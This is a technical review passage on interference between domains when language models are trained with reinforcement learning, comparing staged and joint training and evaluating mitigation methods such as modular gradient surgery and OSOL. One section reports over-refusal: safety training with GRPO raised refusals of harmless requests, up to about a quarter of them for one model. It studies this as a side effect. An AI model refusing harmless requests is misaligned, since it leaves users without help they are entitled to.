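Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles, in that order. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and trained low-rank adapters. For comparison, they repeated the four stages with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from other models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
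|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, joint | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, tested domain only | 85.6 | 48.5 | 38.0 | 17.8 |
| Supervised, in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Supervised, joint | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |

The average relative change in scores was a gain of 24.9% (8.1 percentage points) with reinforcement learning in stages and a loss of 23.1% (7.9 percentage points) with supervised fine-tuning in stages.

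Logic accounts for more than three quarters of the performance lost under supervised training, and scores in the other three domains fell by only about 7% on average. Logic was the last stage, so no later stage can have overwritten it. Supervised training on mathematics alone cut the logic score to 15%, and training on science alone cut it to 10%. The final stage apparently failed to repair such damage. The two methods used different problems for mathematics and code, and the supervised learning rate was about three times as high, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

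A second staged run seems to contradict the first. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, again using GRPO without a KL penalty. Their mathematics score is the average across five sets of competition problems.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
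| Starting model | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| After code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| After mathematics | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| After question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| After creative writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| After retraining on mathematics | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |
| Joint training | 64.80 | 48.61 | 62.11 | 86.97 |
| Trained on tested domain only | 66.84 | 52.67 | 63.31 | 86.24 |

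Mathematics rose to 66.49 and then fell to 57.66, losing 6.6 points during question answering and another 2.2 during creative writing.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Zhu and colleagues compare the final model with the starting model. By that measure the second run also succeeded, with an average relative gain of 28%, because mathematics still ended 14 points above its starting score. Ding and colleagues compare the final score with the score just after the mathematics stage. The closest equivalent in the first study is the model trained on one domain only, which the staged model matched or beat on mathematics, science and logic and trailed by half a point on code.

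Some real difference remains, though the mathematics scores are too imprecise to establish it. The second run lost 38% of its gain in mathematics. In the first study, training on mathematics alone gained at most 3.6 points, so the same proportional loss would be about 1.4 points, which is within the reported margin of ±1.5. Science is a better test because training on science alone gained 13.6 points, and a proportional loss would have been about five points, against a margin of ±1. The staged model kept the whole science gain through two further stages.

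### What cancelling the mean direction proves

To explain their result, Zhu and colleagues compared the weight changes from training on each domain separately. The cosines between these changes averaged about 10⁻⁵ under reinforcement learning and roughly 10⁻¹ or more under supervised fine-tuning. Two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the reinforcement learning changes overlapped no more than unrelated ones would.

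Their theory attributes this to GRPO's advantages:

1. Let S_k be the log-probability gradient of response k in a group of G responses. Write it as the group's mean gradient plus a remainder, δS_k.
2. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the mean gradient, multiplied by that sum, drops out.
3. The prompt's gradient is therefore the average of A_k δS_k, where A_k is the advantage.
4. The expected inner product between the gradients of tasks i and j then has a size of at most V_i V_j, where V² is a bound on the average squared length of the remainders.

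In supervised fine-tuning, nothing cancels, and the corresponding bound depends on the full gradients. Zhu and colleagues measured a length of about 7 for the full gradients and 0.01 for what remains after cancellation.

The algebra is correct, but gradients with a small inner product can still conflict severely. Suppose each correct response to one prompt has gradient (10, 1) and each wrong response has gradient (10, −1), and the reverse is true for a second prompt. Supervised training on correct responses gives the two prompts gradients of (10, 1) and (10, −1), with an inner product of 99 and a cosine of 0.98. GRPO, with two correct and two wrong responses per group, gives (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their inner product is only −1, but their cosine is also −1, so they point in opposite directions. Adam's rescaling would largely undo the reduction in gradient length.

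The cancellation also cannot remove a true conflict between prompts. Subtracting a baseline removes only noise, because the average of ∇log π over a policy's own responses is already zero. Zhu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and this may have produced part of the shared direction they measured.

The theory also doesn't explain why supervised training does harm. A supplementary derivation assumes that all responses share one dominant gradient direction and concludes that supervised gradients from different tasks are nearly parallel. To first order, however, tasks with parallel gradients help each other, so the derivation explains only why supervised changes overlap. The size of the changes is a simpler explanation for the harm. Supervised training moved the weights a distance of about 7.4, compared with 0.03 for reinforcement learning. Second-order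 damage grows with the square of that distance, so at equal curvature it would be about 60,000 times as large for supervised training.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs of tasks may still interfere. With 16 responses per prompt, their bound on the cosine is at least 16 times a measure of how strongly the remainders for two tasks overlap, so it rules out nothing once that measure reaches 1/16. In a counterexample they found, adding the weight changes from separate training on mathematics and on logic games lowered performance by 4.0% on mathematics and 6.0% on the games.

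### Damage behind near-zero cosines

Ding and colleagues also found, in a run that trained on all four domains jointly, that the full-model cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero throughout. The cosine was consistently negative in some attention and feed-forward modules and consistently positive in others, but it was small in both cases. These measurements don't show how the gradients were related while training on question answering was damaging mathematics performance, because that large loss occurred in the staged run.

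The researchers then compared neurons (single channels in the feed-forward layers) across domains. For each domain and layer, they listed the 10% of neurons that training changed most and the 10% that were most active when the model answered. Any two domains shared less than a third of their most-changed neurons, compared with a tenth by chance. Mathematics and question answering shared about two thirds of their most active neurons (0.515 when shared neurons are divided by all neurons on either list). Training on question answering could therefore disturb mathematics by changing neurons that the model uses for mathematics, even if mathematics training had barely changed them.

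Interference through shared neurons can also be positive. For example, training on code raised the mathematics score from 43 to 60, and on the neurons that both domains had changed heavily, the code and mathematics changes mostly pointed in the same direction. The changes for mathematics and question answering opposed each other on average in layers 3 to 6 and agreed in layers 14 to 21. This pattern is consistent with the scores, but with only six pairs of domains it is weak evidence of a cause.

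Ding and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a rollback experiment. Starting from the model after question answering, they reset selected neurons to their values before that stage, without any further training. They favoured neurons that were active in both domains, had changed a lot, and had moved in opposite directions for the two domains. Resetting 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics score, while resetting the same number at random made mathematics slightly worse. A larger rollback, which covered 9.8% of units and included attention weights, raised mathematics from 59.90 to 63.68. This recovered 57.4% of the loss and lowered question answering by 0.13 points. Undoing the whole stage would have lowered question answering by 1.8 points, so much of the harm to mathematics could be removed while keeping most of the gain in question answering.

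The rollback is weaker evidence on whether opposing directions caused the damage, because choosing neurons by shared activity alone, with the same number in each layer, also recovered 20.4%. The random comparison covered only the smaller rollback. Curvature gives some further support. Just after the mathematics stage, the mathematics objective curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as strongly along the larger rollback's direction as along random ones. But by the end of question answering, the curvature in that direction was negative.

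Retraining the final model on mathematics alone for 135 steps repaired far more, raising its mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04. Code and question answering improved slightly, and creative writing lost about half a point. The original mathematics stage had taken 180 steps, so relearning was only somewhat faster than learning, and the recovery doesn't prove that the skill had survived intact.

The retrained model is better evidence of the trade-off among domains. It came within 0.8 points of the single-domain models on mathematics and question answering, 1.6 on code and 0.3 on creative writing. One set of weights could therefore serve all four domains almost as well as four separate models. Most of the lost mathematics performance came from the order of the updates, as in the two-question example, rather than from an unavoidable trade-off in sharing weights. Ding and colleagues ran each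 condition once, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

### Two consecutive updates

If the path the weights take during training matters, comparing gradients at one point may miss the relevant interaction. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Step, One Lead* by making one update on mathematics and then one on chat. They repeated the experiment 32 times from the same Qwen3-4B weights, with different prompts and responses each time. Each update used two prompts with four responses each and changed only the last transformer block and the output layer, about 2.5% of the weights. They measured the damage to mathematics by how much the chat update lowered the log-likelihood of stored responses to other mathematics prompts.

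Conflict between the two gradients at the starting weights did not predict the damage. The rank correlation was −0.19 for the whole gradient and −0.22 for a score computed module by module, and both intervals included zero. Nine of the 16 plotted repetitions had positive cosines, and some of those nine still showed substantial damage.

A measure of how much the chat update reverses the mathematics update tracked damage better. It uses tokens from a separate set of stored mathematics responses. If the mathematics update lowers a token's log-probability and the chat update then raises it, the token contributes the product of the two changes' sizes. For example, a fall of 0.02 followed by a rise of 0.03 contributes 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006. Other tokens contribute nothing. The average over tokens had a correlation of 0.40 with damage (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69).

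The comparison gives reversal an advantage because larger updates produce more reversal and probably more damage, whereas a cosine does not depend on their size. The conflict score is also zero for every positive cosine, so it cannot rank the repetitions in which the gradients agreed.

The result is also not a fair test of first-order theory, which predicts damage from the gradient on the damaged prompts and the optimizer's actual step. Lin and colleagues used the gradient on different mathematics prompts, and the chat step was far from a pure chat gradient because Adam's running average still included the mathematics gradient. At their decay rate of 0.9, the mathematics gradient made up 47% of the average used for the chat step, if the optimizer started fresh before the mathematics update.

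The damage measure tracks the likelihood of stored responses sampled from the starting model. These responses were not required to be correct, so a fall in their likelihood does not necessarily mean a fall in accuracy. The reversal score requires both updates, so it can only be computed after the interaction has occurred. Lin and colleagues base their training method on the first update's effect alone, which only modestly predicted which tokens would rebound.

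### Models, adapters, order and tasks

Zhu and colleagues repeated their staged run without adapters, training all the weights of models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Over six benchmarks, staged reinforcement learning gained 10.2 and 7.5 points on average, slightly more than the 9.3 and 6.5 points from training on each domain alone, so adapters do not explain the staged run's success.

The choice of model matters more. When Ding and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning on mathematics and then question answering, its mathematics score fell by only 0.6 points, compared with 6.6 for the Qwen model. However, the Phi run skipped the code stage, and its mathematics stage had raised the question-answering score from 39 to 47, so the two domains may have had more in common for that model.

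The order of training domains has large effects, but they differ between studies. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on pairs of domains with GRPO. Training on science alone gave a science score of 38.3%. Adding mathematics afterwards cut it to 25.4%, while training on mathematics first raised it to 40.8%. Zhu and colleagues used only one order, which also put mathematics before science. Ding and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry. Question answering, which included many science questions, kept a score of 63.0 when mathematics came second, but the mathematics score fell when question answering came second.

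Part of the fall in science scores may be due to the form of the model's answers. The untrained model scored about 10% on the science test, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of the gain from science training must therefore have come from learning to give usable answers, and later training on mathematics may have undone some of that learning.

The tasks also differ. Most of the drop in the mathematics score came from training on question answering, which has checkable answers. In a separate run by Ding and colleagues, training on creative writing directly after mathematics left the mathematics score at 67.2, about the same as after mathematics training alone, even though another model judges the creative writing responses. The competition problems also left more room for scores to rise or fall than the test in the first study, where the starting model already scored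 83%.

No study has varied these factors one at a time. The remaining difference most plausibly comes from the particular model and pair of tasks. Cosines were near zero in both studies, so they could not have been used to predict which run was about to decline in performance.

### When training is joint

The compromise policy arises in joint training, which usually lowered scores in these studies by less than staged training did at its worst. In Ding and colleagues' joint run, the model scored 2.0 points below the single-domain model in mathematics, 4.1 below in code and 1.2 below in question answering, but 0.7 above in creative writing. In Zhu and colleagues' adapter runs, joint training scored below single-domain training on all four tasks, by 5.3 points on science. When they trained all the weights, the largest shortfall on any benchmark was 1.0 point for the smaller model and 2.4 for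 the larger.

Shortfalls like these count as negative transfer when it is defined by comparing runs, but conflicting gradients need not be the cause. Ding and colleagues' chosen joint model had trained for 1,035 steps with a quarter of each batch from mathematics, equivalent to about 259 full batches of mathematics, compared with 525 for the mathematics-only model. The joint model's shortfall may simply be due to less training on mathematics, although the researchers trained until convergence and chose the checkpoint with the best average score.

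*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* varied the shares of mathematics and chat in joint runs on Qwen-2.5-7B, from 1:9 to 9:1. The jointly trained models still scored below the best single-domain ones. Changing the shares shifted performance between the domains but did not close this gap. This is what one would expect if no single set of weights could reach both targets, or if training stopped before the model reached them.

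The reference model in that study stayed fixed during joint training but changed during staged training, and changing the reference changes the training target. Suppose one logit controls the answers to both questions about primes and β is 0.5. With a fixed reference, training on 97 and then on 91 ends at the target for 91, where success on 97 is 12%. If the second stage uses the first stage's model as its reference, the logit shifts of +2 and −2 cancel and training ends at even odds, the same compromise as joint training with equal shares. A comparison of staged and joint runs with a KL penalty therefore has to account for the reference as well as the order.

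Joint training can also help. Yang and colleagues' joint run on mathematics, science and logic scored 95.4% on logic, compared with 88.1% for logic training alone and 63.8% for the worst staged order. The gain over logic training alone is uncertain because the logic-only model had scored 97.7% in tests during training. The 9.6-point difference between that model's two scores is much too small to explain the joint run's 31.6-point lead over the worst staged order.

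### Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes

Safety training combines prompts that look alike but need opposite responses. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to poison a neighbour but should say which garden plants poison dogs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes unnecessary refusals to the high similarity of such prompts' gradients, although it does not measure gradients under reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, measured the errors themselves. The table gives percentages before and after ordinary GRPO, using one of their three tests of harmful requests.

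| Model | Harmful responses | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 49.7 → 12.4 | 0.4 → 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 53.2 → 36.5 | 1.2 → 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.0 → 34.5 | 0.8 → 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4 → 30.1 | 0.4 → 2.0 |

The model with the largest drop in harmful responses also had the largest rise in unnecessary refusals. The Qwen3 models may have avoided this side effect partly because training changed their responses to harmful requests so little. Negative interference would produce this pattern, but four models are too few to separate its effect from that of other differences between them.

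Adding harmless prompts to safety training reduces the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but does not remove it. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports a better balance between safety and refusal when harmless prompts, with their own reward for helpfulness, are added to the harmful ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) used GRPO on both kinds of prompt and found that the safety of final answers levelled off early, while the reward for safe reasoning on harmful prompts continued to update the model and made unnecessary refusals worse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training with one harmless prompt for every five harmful ones. Refusal of harmful requests improved during reinforcement learning, but compliance with harmless ones declined. Increasing the model from 100 to 501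 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe, cut unnecessary refusals by 48.7% in relative terms, but performance on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Greater capacity may have helped the model tell the two kinds of request apart.

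## Trials of methods meant to reduce interference

A model trained jointly on several domains often scores a few points below the best single-domain models. Researchers have tried to close this gap by reweighting tasks or prompts, changing the direction of each update, preventing one update from undoing the last, and training the domains separately.

### More weight for weak tasks

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, try to raise the score on the weakest task without giving up much of the average. Maximizing the lowest reward alone worked badly. Nearly all the weight moved to whichever task was currently worst, and the others got almost no training. They therefore combine two signals for each task k, its average reward J_k and the improvement I_k that the latest update made to its GRPO objective:

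s_k = I_k + λJ_k

A task gains weight when its s_k is below the weighted average. Suppose two tasks have equal weights and rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, and the last update improved only the weaker task's objective, by 0.1. At λ = 0.2, the values of s_k are 0.16 and 0.18, so the stronger task gains weight because it has stalled. At λ = 1, they are 0.8 and 0.5, so the weaker task gains weight.

For a small gradient step, I_k is proportional to the inner product of the task's gradient and the update, so it is much like an agreement score for tasks. A task that the update harms therefore tends to gain weight, and this doesn't require computing a separate gradient for each task. At λ = 0, the derivation gives the same weights as MGDA, which make the weighted average of the task gradients as short as possible.

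The method also controls which prompts enter the batch. If 75% of the response groups for one task carry no reward signal, compared with 25% for another, drawing equally from both gives three times as many informative prompts for the second task. The sampler discards the uninformative prompts and draws more until each task has its intended share, or until it reaches a limit on extra draws.

Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, logic puzzles and ARC, in which the model must infer the rule behind a few examples. One baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also replaces uninformative prompts but does not control each task's share. The table gives accuracy in percent.

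| Training | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3 | 52.0 |
| GRPO with adaptive weights | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| DAPO | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Balanced sampling with equal weights | 54.6 | 68.9 |

The full method, with λ = 0.25, reached 58.8% on the worst task, and its average was also higher than DAPO's. It beat GRPO by 28.5 points on the worst task. DAPO accounts for 22.3 of those points, balanced sampling for 2.0, and adaptive weights for 4.2. So most of the gain probably came from replacing prompts that carry no signal, which would help even if no tasks conflicted.

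Each task had 200 test problems. If the model answered each one once, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 6.2-point lead over DAPO is suggestive at best. But the method also led in two other settings. On nine tasks, it reached 46.3% on the worst one, about 6 points above DAPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, ARC and science questions, it reached 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for DAPO. Raising λ generally improved the score on the worst task but lowered the average.

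The sampler made each step about 10% slower than DAPO's. Even so, a run with λ = 0.2 reached 50% on its worst task after 38.6 hours, compared with 98 hours for DAPO.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also adjusts how often each domain appears in training, but it favours domains whose gradients align with those of the others. Across six domains, it reports gains of up to 3.7 points over a sampler that considers only how much the model can learn from each domain, with less than 1% extra computing time. Performance fell sharply without the alignment term. This is fairly direct evidence that relationships between domains are useful for choosing the mixture. By contrast, Wu and colleagues mostly lost accuracy when they favoured tasks with large gradients.

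### Less weight for uncertain prompts

GUPO, the method of Guo and colleagues, changes the weights of individual prompts. It treats a prompt's gradient as unreliable if small changes in the model's last trainable layer alter it a lot:

1. Estimate a range of plausible weights for the last layer.
2. Recompute each prompt's gradient at several points in that range, using the same responses.
3. Convert the variance of these gradients into an uncertainty u_b between 0 and 1 for each prompt b.
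4. Give the prompt a weight of (1 − η)/B + η(1 − u_b)/Σ(1 − u), where B is the number of prompts in the batch.

The best setting in the GUPO paper's tests was η = 0.1, which splits 90% of the total weight equally among the prompts. With two prompts, neither can then receive more than 55%, and uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.6 give weights of 51.7% and 48.3%. For the earlier pair of gradients, (1, 0) and (−2, 1), both tasks improve only if the first gradient has between 67% and 71% of the weight, so GUPO could not prevent the harm at this setting.

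Two prompts with opposite gradients and equal uncertainty keep equal weights, so u_b does not measure conflict. The weighting rule may partly adjust for gradient length, since a gradient that is twice as long everywhere in the range has four times the variance and gets less weight.

Guo and colleagues compared average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. GUPO scored 63.4 against GRPO's 60.7 on DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, 55.4 against 52.4 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and 71.4 against 69.6 on the 7-billion-parameter version. It beat the best of the other methods by 0.5 to 1.7 points, but none of those methods used gradient surgery. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so each problem is worth 3.3 points on them.

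Gains of two or three points are surprisingly large for such a small change in the prompt weights. In single-update tests, GUPO also improved validation likelihood more than GRPO did, including on batches with many conflicts. Randomly reassigning the same weights among the prompts would show whether the gains come from the uncertainty estimates.

### Surgery on each module

Modular gradient surgery applies PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient, separately to each module, such as one layer's attention block. Suppose two tasks have gradients (2, 3) and (2, −1), where each coordinate is a module with a single weight. Their inner product is 4 − 3 = 1, so ordinary PCGrad leaves them unchanged, and the summed update (4, 2) improves the tasks at rates of 14 and 6. The gradients conflict in the second module, so modular surgery removes both there. The update becomes (4, 0),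 and each task improves at a rate of 8. The modular rule can therefore change an update that would have harmed neither task.

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* argues, by contrast, that a severe conflict in one module can cause ordinary PCGrad to project the whole model's gradient, which may slow learning in modules that had no conflict. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks. The two-domain runs used mathematics and chat, and the three-domain run added instruction following.

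| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, two domains | Qwen-2.5-7B, two domains | Llama-3.1-8B, three domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 25.9 | 40.4 | 27.3 |
| PCGrad on the whole gradient | 30.1 | 44.2 | 30.3 |
| Modular surgery | 30.2 | 44.9 | 32.6 |

With two domains, ordinary PCGrad achieved almost all of the improvement. The modular version had a clearer advantage with three.

Much of the gain on Qwen came from one chat test, AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic evaluator judges the responses. The score rose from 26.2 with plain training to 59.3 with modular surgery, which accounts for 3.0 of the 4.5 points gained on the overall average. The mathematics average rose only from 58.9 to 60.0.

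In the ablations, leaving the normalization layers out of the surgery sharply lowered both mathematics and chat performance, although these layers contain the fewest weights. Restricting surgery to the 1% of modules with the largest gradients improved chat but lowered mathematics. Conflict in the normalization layers may be unusually important, but repeated runs would be needed to rule out chance. The paper describes the overhead of modular surgery as negligible.

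### Using curvature and earlier changes

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a method called CGPO in *Boosting Multi-Domain Reasoning of LLMs via Curvature-Guided Policy Optimization*. According to a summary on the website PaperNotes, CGPO splits each batch by domain and updates the weights for one domain at a time, in random order, so each later gradient is computed using weights already updated for the earlier domains.

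For plain gradient steps, a short calculation shows the effect. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of two domains, and H_A and H_B the matrices of second derivatives of their objectives. After a step ηg_A, the gradient for domain B is about g_B + ηH_B g_A. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total change in the weights is

η(g_A + g_B) + ½η²(H_A g_B + H_B g_A)

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the gradient of g_A · g_B. Random ordering therefore moves the weights slightly towards values where the two gradients agree better, without anyone computing H. But *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) points out that this effect is second-order in the step size, while the effect of one prompt's update on another is first-order. With small steps, the correction may be much weaker than the interference.

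*CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) trains a model in stages and records the main directions in which each stage changed the weights. It splits each later step into parts along those directions and a remainder. It multiplies a part by 1.2 if it continues an earlier change and by 0.2 if it reverses one, and leaves the remainder unchanged. For example, if an earlier stage raised only the first of two weights, a step of (5, 3) becomes (6, 3), and a step of (−5, 3) becomes (−1, 3). The method adjusts the step after Adam has rescaled it, so the rescaling cannot undo the adjustment.

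The rule assumes that continuing an earlier change helps. If the earlier stage reached its optimum and the loss is quadratic, moving further in the same direction raises the loss as much as moving back the same distance. The assumption is more plausible if the earlier stage stopped short of its optimum.

CARE-RL averaged 47.9 on Qwen2.5-7B and 50.7 on Qwen3-4B, 1.0 and 0.9 points above the strongest of the baselines, which included modular surgery. Zhang and colleagues trained adapters with one random seed and reported that the projection added less than 1% overhead. The method also includes a new reward model for chat, so its overall lead does not measure the effect of the projection alone.

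### Discouraging reversals

Lin and colleagues designed their method, OSOL, to limit how far each update reverses the previous one. Every batch still contains all the domains, but a schedule picks one as the focus domain, and its responses receive more weight. The algorithm then adds a correction:

1. Score the tokens in the focus domain's responses with the current weights and with the weights from before the last update.
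2. Select the tokens whose log-probability fell.
3. Lower the advantages of these tokens, most of all for those that fell furthest.
4. Scale the corrections so that their standard deviation is 3% of that of the ordinary advantages.

If three tokens changed by −0.03, −0.01 and +0.02, their corrections before scaling are −0.83, −0.28 and 0. The correction makes the current update less likely to raise a token's probability if the last update lowered it.

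In the experiment that motivated OSOL, Lin and colleagues followed mathematics responses through a mathematics update and then a chat update. OSOL instead corrects responses from the domain that the current update favours. If a mathematics update has just made a good chat response less likely, the correction discourages chat training from restoring it. The size of a token's fall in probability is also a weak guide to whether it will rebound. Among the 5% of tokens ranked highest by this measure, 66% rebounded, compared with 58% of all tokens that had fallen.

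Lin and colleagues trained two models on equal amounts of mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. The scores are averages over the four domains, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4279 | 0.2241 |
| GRPO | 0.4300 | 0.3511 |
| GRPO with a small KL penalty | 0.4312 | 0.3700 |
| Modular surgery | 0.4560 | 0.3266 |
| CGPO | 0.4528 | 0.3528 |
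| OSOL | 0.4822 | 0.3735 |

On the larger model, OSOL scored 2.6 points higher than modular surgery on a 100-point scale, a relative gain of 5.7%. Nearly two thirds of that lead came from code. The instruction-following score fell from 0.210 in the starting model to 0.193 by the end of training.

The results on the smaller model support OSOL much less. OSOL scored only 0.0035 higher overall than GRPO with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.001), and it scored lower in three of the four domains. Adding the KL penalty to plain GRPO produced 84% of the improvement that OSOL did.

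The table also provides an independent test of the other two methods, modular surgery and CGPO. Both helped the larger model. On the smaller one, CGPO made almost no difference, and modular surgery lowered the average because the code score fell from 0.212 to 0.088.

In ablations on the smaller model, removing the correction lowered the average from 0.3735 to 0.3600. Assigning the corrections to tokens at random gave 0.1838, and keeping the correction but weighting all domains equally gave 0.1815. Both of these runs scored below the starting model and appear to have collapsed. Plain GRPO, which also weights the domains equally, reached 0.3511. The two low scores are stronger evidence of fragile training than of the value of the missing parts, and they make differences of 0.01 or less between single runs hard to trust.

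### Training domains apart

In Parallel-RL, Zhu and colleagues train a separate copy of the starting model on each task, which can be done in parallel, and then merge the weight changes. They expected this to work because the changes for different tasks were nearly at right angles. They report that the merged model matches single-task performance and that training is more efficient.

Adding weight changes from separate training runs can give lower success than joint training, as in the model with one private weight per question and one shared weight. With β = 0.5 and even odds at the start, training on either question alone raises its private weight to 1 and moves the shared weight by 1, up for 97 and down for 91. Adding the changes leaves both private weights at 1 and the shared weight at 0, so success on each question is 73%, compared with 88% after joint training.

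These changes have a cosine of −1/2, but changes at right angles can also interact through curvature. Zhu and colleagues note that Parallel-RL requires techniques for both selecting tasks and merging. The merging method also matters. In the modular surgery study, a Qwen model merged by simple averaging scored 31.4, compared with 40.4 for plain joint training, and chat accounts for almost all of the difference. Averaging two models halves each change, which adding the changes avoids.

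Another option is to train a specialist for each domain and then train one model to imitate the specialists' responses (distillation). *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* cites DeepSeek-V3.2 and Omni-Thinker among multi-domain efforts that often rely on complex pipelines or distillation. Separate training lets each domain have its own settings. In the staged runs of Zhang and colleagues, for example, mathematics used twice as many responses per prompt as chat, twice the maximum response length, and five times the learning rate.

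Distillation could also help with ray interference. Supervised learning removed the plateaus in Schaul and colleagues' bandit, and a specialist can supply correct responses to prompts that the joint model rarely solves. But the final model still has one set of weights, and if no setting of those weights reaches every target, distillation can only change which compromise training produces.

A developer's choice of pipeline shows what its engineers found workable, but measuring the benefit of separation requires a joint run with the same data and computing budget. Ramesh and colleagues compared staged training with joint training in this way on their nine tasks, with 720 steps in total. The best staged run reached 41.1% on its worst task, about the same as joint training with DAPO and below the 46.3% of their method. The result also depended on the order of the stages.

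### Baselines, repeated runs and individual prompts

None of these comparisons shows that a new method beats carefully tuned fixed weights. The modular surgery study came closest to testing this, by varying the shares of mathematics and chat in plain joint training. Ramesh and colleagues tried several values of λ, and Guo and colleagues tuned two settings of GUPO, but both compared their methods with plain GRPO baselines that weighted tasks or prompts equally. In older multi-task tests, well-chosen fixed weights often matched the special rules. A simple check would be to average the task weights over a Multi-Task GRPO run and then train again with those weights fixed.

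Variation between runs is also largely unknown. CARE-RL used one seed, and the main results for the other methods do not include a spread across training runs. Lin and colleagues' 32 repetitions covered only the two-update experiment, not full training. OSOL's 0.0035 lead on the smaller model and CARE-RL's leads of about one point are therefore too small to establish an advantage. Ramesh and colleagues' 12.6-point gain on the worst task with their larger model is less likely to be due to chance.

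The studies report scores by task or domain, which show some losses, such as OSOL's fall in instruction following. They do not report how much the success rate on each prompt changed or how far it ended from the tilted target. For runs without a KL penalty, such as those of Ramesh and colleagues, the target would instead be the success rate after training on that prompt alone. An average gain of 3 points over 100 prompts could come from 10 prompts that gain 50 points each and 20 that lose 10 each, while the other 70 stay the same.

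### Other causes of a better average

A method can raise the average score without reducing harmful conflict. Replacing uninformative prompts gives the model more to learn from, and reweighting can favour tasks that have more room to improve. Gradient surgery changes both the effective weights and the length of the update. Keeping the policy closer to the reference model may prevent damage from noisy steps as well as from other prompts. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a small KL penalty, which does not compare domains, raised the average more than either modular surgery or CGPO.

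A better test of gradient surgery would compare a run that projects conflicting gradients with a control run that makes projections of the same size in random directions, keeping task weights and update lengths the same in both. Before either run, researchers would measure each prompt's agreement score with enough responses to distinguish real conflict from noise. If surgery works by reducing conflict, it should improve results more than the control does, and prompts with negative scores should gain the most.
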